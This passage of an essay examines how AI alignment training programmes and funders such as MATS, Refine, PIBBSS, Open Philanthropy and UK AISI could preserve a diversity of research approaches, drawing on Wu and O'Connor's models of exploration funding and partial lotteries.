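The order is sensible if people can still question a model after they have absorbed it. Members in March's simulation can't, because they lose their old belief when they adopt the code's. Real people can remember an old objection, and they could do so more easily if they wrote down their own view of the problem before meeting a mentor. The research plan comes a month too late for this, but a shorter version at the start would take each fellow perhaps an afternoon.

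### Leventov's letter

Roman Leventov, an independent researcher, wrote an open letter to MATS in 2023 asking it to teach more philosophy of science. Leventov argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at it because their field has no paradigm and its central concept, risk, is poorly understood. University students pick it up from their supervisors over several years, but a fellowship lasts only months. Leventov found almost nothing on method or research strategy in the previous cohort's seminars, apart from a session on technical writing and a debate about how much to invest in interpretability.

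Such teaching could help people notice the assumptions in a syllabus, including those shared by every approach in it. But the letter contains no evidence that researchers who study philosophy of science choose more varied or better projects. A critic replied that engineering is better training than Leventov allowed, because people who can quickly run experiments are less likely to stay wrong.

MATS answered that it had already held workshops on research strategy and planned more, including some on originality. But mentors have the final say on which projects they offer, and fellows choose whether to attend the general seminars. Fellows who already question their mentor's approach seem the most likely to attend a seminar on questioning assumptions, just as optional readings mostly reach people who are looking for them.

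Leventov also suggested inviting philosophers of mind such as Thomas Metzinger and Andy Clark to tell fellows about their blind spots. The MATS respondent thought they could give interesting seminars but worried that they might encourage people to think of advanced AI as humanlike. The worry may be justified, but it also shows a difficulty with inviting outsiders, since the people who choose them judge them partly by the field's existing picture of the problem.

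### Refine

The one direct attempt to train people to produce new research agendas was Refine, an incubator that Adam Shimi ran at Conjecture, an AI safety company, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Five people took part from August to October 2022.

Shimi started from the view that no existing approach looked like a complete solution. In the history of science, Shimi argued, hard questions have often yielded to many partial and mistaken attempts, each of which revealed something. Alignment therefore needed more people attacking it from very different angles, and three things stood in their way:

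- Newcomers learned from established researchers and absorbed their assumptions about what the problem was. Shimi thought MATS worked like an accelerated doctorate in existing agendas, and that AGI Safety Fundamentals was strongly coloured by Ngo's assumptions.
- Many believed, wrongly in Shimi's view, that they first had to read all the literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning.
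- People who tried to work alone got almost no feedback.

The programme's design followed from this diagnosis. Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. Over the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed each one's assumptions and failings with Shimi, and either developed it or wrote it up and moved on. Shimi was a general mentor and had no research agenda for them to join. Several established researchers agreed to judge some of the results.

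Four participants came from continental Europe and one from South-East Asia. Two were already deeply involved in alignment, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Shimi was looking for resourceful people whose ways of thinking were unusual in the field.

A few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi published the results in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Refine had aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas, and by that measure it scored 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but neither idea was radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

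It did better by other measures. Participants wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, and several researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply, though other feedback was negative. In the exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend the programme and had gained more from it than from what they would otherwise have done. A course can therefore do well on the usual measures of success without widening the field.

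Shimi blamed the failure partly on how Refine recruited and selected participants. It had advertised on websites and chat groups for rationalists and effective altruists, so its applicants were alike in many ways, and it had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. It also had not selected strongly enough for people who wanted to start at once, generated their own ideas, learned from mistakes and could bear the strain of working alone. Most participants had most of these traits, but each needed to improve on at least one.

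The programme had also given participants too little grounding. Shimi now thought they should have started with a broad survey of existing work, exercises in explaining how their research would help, and an attempt to find flaws in models of alignment. Mentors would then have spent less time translating participants' ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

Shimi designed Refine partly to avoid shaping participants' thinking early, but concluded that they needed to know the field better. His conclusion counts against trying to protect originality by keeping newcomers away from the standard material. A broad survey course may therefore be part of the remedy, provided that it covers many approaches and teaches people to criticise them.

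Five people are too few to show that incubators don't work. If each participant in a programme like this had a 20% chance of success, about a third of cohorts of five would still have no successes. Shimi also judged the results within weeks, while a new research agenda may take years to develop. There was nothing to compare the results with, and when a reader asked for similar figures from MATS, Shimi did not know of any.

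Shimi later also doubted the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. That might be right if there were plenty of time, or if Shimi had no ideas to pursue. But Shimi had a plan to pursue at Conjecture's epistemology team, and thought other people were better at running programmes. MATS and others had also begun to support conceptual research, which hardly any programme did when Shimi conceived Refine. Shimi thought the main remaining gap was in reaching people with very different backgrounds.

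One participant in MATS's 2021–22 pilot said it was more open-ended and more concerned with diversity than later cohorts, which were closer to apprenticeships. If so, as MATS grew, it moved away from some of Refine's aims. Apprenticeships are easier to run at scale because each mentor already has projects to offer.

### People from other disciplines, and separate venues

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits researchers who study intelligent behaviour in other fields. This counteracts selection, which changing a reading list cannot do. The study of scientists' deaths gives this approach some support, because many of the important new ideas in it came from outsiders. Wu and O'Connor also describe a model by Fazelpour and Steel in which people tend to conform to members of their own group. In this model, mixed communities learn better than uniform ones when conformity is mild,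 because the presence of another group weakens the pressure to conform.

Outsiders take longer to become useful, and they may know too little about alignment to see where their expertise applies. They are also hard to recruit. Shimi noted that PIBBSS had assembled a more varied group than other programmes, but had trouble attracting people from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. A programme can easily recruit instead from neighbouring fields, like physics and neuroscience, whose members already read the same forums as alignment researchers.

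A separate venue makes researchers' contacts overlap less. At ILIAD, the conference for alignment theory, researchers can meet collaborators who know the same mathematics and present a result without first justifying their whole approach. Wu and O'Connor cite an argument by Smaldino and O'Connor that dividing science into disciplines protects different methods from people's tendency to conform. Contact between disciplines still matters, as contact between teams did in the group experiments.

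In 2026 ILIAD and Principles of Intelligence replaced a joint residency with new programmes, including a fellowship. Theory now has its own route into the field, with training attached to a venue, so it depends less on being included in BlueDot's syllabus. But this route could also become insular. If a theory conference attracts only people who already accept its methods, nobody there will question whether the methods are useful, and researchers elsewhere won't learn about the useful ones.

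### Why fund exploration instead of limiting contact

Zollman's model suggests that researchers might do better if they saw fewer of each other's results. Wu and O’Connor consider this a poor policy in most cases. Journals could publish more slowly and funders could pay for fewer conferences, but researchers would still want to share their work. If a problem was easy, the community would have slowed itself down with almost no benefit. If the community restricted contact too much, it could split into lasting camps.

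They do make an exception for temporary separation. Four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project worked separately, using different methods, to produce images of a black hole before comparing them. Because the teams could not have copied each other's mistakes, the similarity of the images was strong evidence that they were accurate. Alignment teams could check a disputed finding about a model in the same way. This would keep the tests of a given idea varied, but it would not protect the range of ideas being studied.

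Wu and O'Connor prefer to use funding to widen exploration. They start from a good strategy for a single gambler, which is to usually play the slot machine that looks best but occasionally try another. A community could do the same by keeping a few researchers on less promising approaches while everyone shares results. Funders could support this by giving most of their money to the leading approaches and reserving a smaller share for others.

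Reserved funding has an advantage over the safeguards inside courses because it doesn't require anyone to hold unusual beliefs. Even if a common curriculum persuaded every researcher that one approach was best, a funder could still pay some of them to work on another. But reserved funding wouldn't help with an approach that nobody had thought of.

Researchers who explore are less likely to discover anything, so they can expect less credit, and in alignment they may also fail to get the next fellowship or job. Wu and O'Connor argue that fairness may require paying them extra, which would also encourage more people to explore. They suggest long grants for groups that would otherwise lose their funding, since people with specialised skills and equipment can't easily switch topics whenever a funder wants more variety. In the invented example based on Wentworth's argument, only 13 of 100 people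 were still working on hard problems after three years. If the others left for lack of money, three-year grants would have kept all of them for that period, including many who would have produced few results.

Reviewers often disagree about which unusual proposals are promising, and tend to prefer safe and familiar ones. A partial lottery is one solution. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and enough money for 20, and reviewers rank ten unorthodox proposals between 30th and 60th. If the funder follows the ranking, it supports none of them. Suppose it instead rejects the bottom 30, funds the top ten and draws ten more at random from the remaining 60. There is then an 86% chance that at least one unorthodox proposal gets a grant, and on average 1.7 do. But of the ten proposals ranked 11th to 20th, about eight lose a grant they would otherwise have received. A weighted lottery, which gives higher-ranked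 proposals a better chance, would reduce that loss but help the unorthodox proposals less.

Philanthropists and governments can't coordinate research that companies pay for. In the United States, businesses fund 72% of research and development across all fields. Wu and O’Connor therefore also want companies to share more of their findings, perhaps after a delay so that companies still have a reason to do the research. In alignment, sharing could matter most for failures. If a company has tried an unorthodox method and dropped it, outsiders could save time by learning why, or they might notice that the test was unfair.

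### What funders do now

Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). It listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites, and warned that it would set a "high bar" for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new ways to align superintelligence. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid these three.

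The only area specifically for new agendas was among the hardest to get money for, which is nearly the reverse of reserved funding. This may be justified, because ambitious plans are easy to write and hard to assess. But Open Philanthropy acknowledged that existing approaches might all be insufficient for superintelligence, and that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. A curriculum with the same bias would prepare people well for these grants, so the curriculum and the funding would reinforce each other.

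The call did encourage variety within some approaches. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, wanted interpretability researchers to explore alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which it described as the most widely studied method.

Since changing its name, the funder has said it doesn't want growth to make it more cautious. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists a willingness to bet on "neglected (and sometimes weird) topics" among the things the funder hopes to keep, though the letter covers all its causes, not just AI. Through Project Tailwind, the funder is also looking for founders to build institutions around AI safety problems that nobody is responsible for. This could help an approach that no organization hires for.

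Coefficient Giving staff also mentor MATS fellows in grantmaking. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows may investigate neglected projects, pitch them to possible grantees and help write future calls for proposals. Fellows with unusual views could bring in ideas that senior staff have missed. But if most fellows have taken the same courses as the applicants, that training will influence both sides of the grant process.

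The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has looked more widely for research to fund. It leads the Alignment Project, a fund it runs with companies, charities and other governments. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict.

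UK AISI organised its priorities as questions for each discipline, so an economist could begin with a problem in economics instead of an alignment syllabus. That makes the fund a safeguard against both selection and shared beliefs, but it still has some of the usual bias. *Our priority research areas* explains that some subjects, such as scalable oversight and debate, get more detail because UK AISI's staff and collaborators have worked on them. About a fifth of the fund's £27 million came from OpenAI, and other AI companies also contributed.

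The support is not secure either. AISI had planned to take applications for a second round in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants. An economist may be willing to spend two years on alignment but reluctant to build a career on it without the prospect of further funding. Time limits are common elsewhere too. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers grants of up to $5 million or more for projects lasting one to three years.

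The largest funders do give continuing support to some unorthodox theory, at least once somebody has spent years developing it. ALTER (2026), an Israeli organisation, reports that AISI, the British research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy are funding the theorist Vanessa Kosoy and a research team until about the end of 2027. Shimi had named Kosoy as one of the researchers whose independence Refine hoped to reproduce.

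New agendas depend more on small, quick grants. Manifund gives individual researchers money to distribute as they see fit, and its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that four of them gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which brought a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The example shows that a large funder can adopt an approach after somebody else has taken the early risk, but Manifund chose it while raising money, and it doesn't show how often such grants fail.

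Money from outside the field can also pay for that early stage. AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people, uses its profits to pursue what it calls neglected approaches. It reasons that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible directions, so the popular ones may be the best only among similar approaches. If ten neglected ideas each had an independent 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 26%.

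But AE Studio's ten ideas are not independent. Five involve neuroscience or brain-computer interfaces, which the company specialises in, and four concern recruitment, business or politics rather than a research method. If all ten ideas in the numerical example depended on the same assumption, which had a 30% chance of being true, and each idea still had a 3% chance of success overall, the chance of at least one success would fall to 20%. So a new funder adds variety mainly by having different biases from other funders.

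The same test applies to the growing number of large donors. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total, that Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million in 2026, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million. Having several funders gives a rejected researcher more chances, but this helps much less if they all consult the same advisers. Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders coordinate openly, so that one can branch out when another concentrates on a single topic.

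### The case against protecting weak ideas

Every safeguard takes people, money or attention away from approaches that most researchers consider better. If powerful AI arrives soon, the field may not get those resources back. Safeguards will also protect some ideas that are unpopular because they are bad.

Leventov made a strong version of this argument in the discussion of the letter to MATS, saying that, given short timelines and limited resources, the best number of conceptual approaches was probably five to seven, or even fewer. Leventov expected developers to use several approaches together, each making up for gaps in the others, and thought that three or four sound ones would cover almost everything that matters. Leventov therefore argued that researchers should finish developing the approaches they have instead of looking for more. The MATS respondent was less confident, and saw some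 chance that alignment would need radically new paradigms.

Their disagreement is partly about how the existing approaches might fail. A handful may be enough if they would fail for unrelated reasons, but not if they all share an assumption that turns out to be false.

The effect of protection also depends on the size of the field. In the model with a main approach and a less promising rival, moving 20 of 100 people to the rival raises the chance of success from 0.596 to 0.641. In a field of 20, moving the same share (four people) lowers it from 0.379 to 0.355. The objection to protection was therefore stronger when alignment had only a few dozen researchers. It still applies to scarce skills, such as experienced mentoring.

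If timelines are short, it makes more sense to keep funding existing unorthodox directions than to train people to invent new ones. A programme like Refine has to find unusual people, train them and wait for their ideas to mature, which could take many years. Continuing to pay a small group that already has results costs little and preserves expertise that would be slow to rebuild.

Leventov also thought that AI systems would soon do much of the research themselves, and that training should therefore produce people who can find the flaws in a proposal. The MATS respondent doubted that generating and evaluating ideas were such distinct roles, since AI systems might criticise each other's work. If Leventov is right, the field could need fewer people to invent approaches, but it would have another reason to keep people with different training, because reviewers who have all learned the same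 account of alignment are likely to miss the same flaws.

Funders also need a way to end protection for unorthodox work. Wu and O'Connor accept that funders should sometimes reduce support for fringe research. Small initial grants limit the money lost on a mistake. Twenty grants of $150,000 cost $3 million, and if each had an independent 5% chance of starting something valuable, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. The funder would still have to recognise the successful project and stop paying for most of the others. That is feasible when a method can be tested on a model within a year. For a theory that may take ten years to produce a usable result, a funder can check whether the mathematics is correct and whether other researchers have begun to use it, but neither check shows that the theory will help align AI systems.
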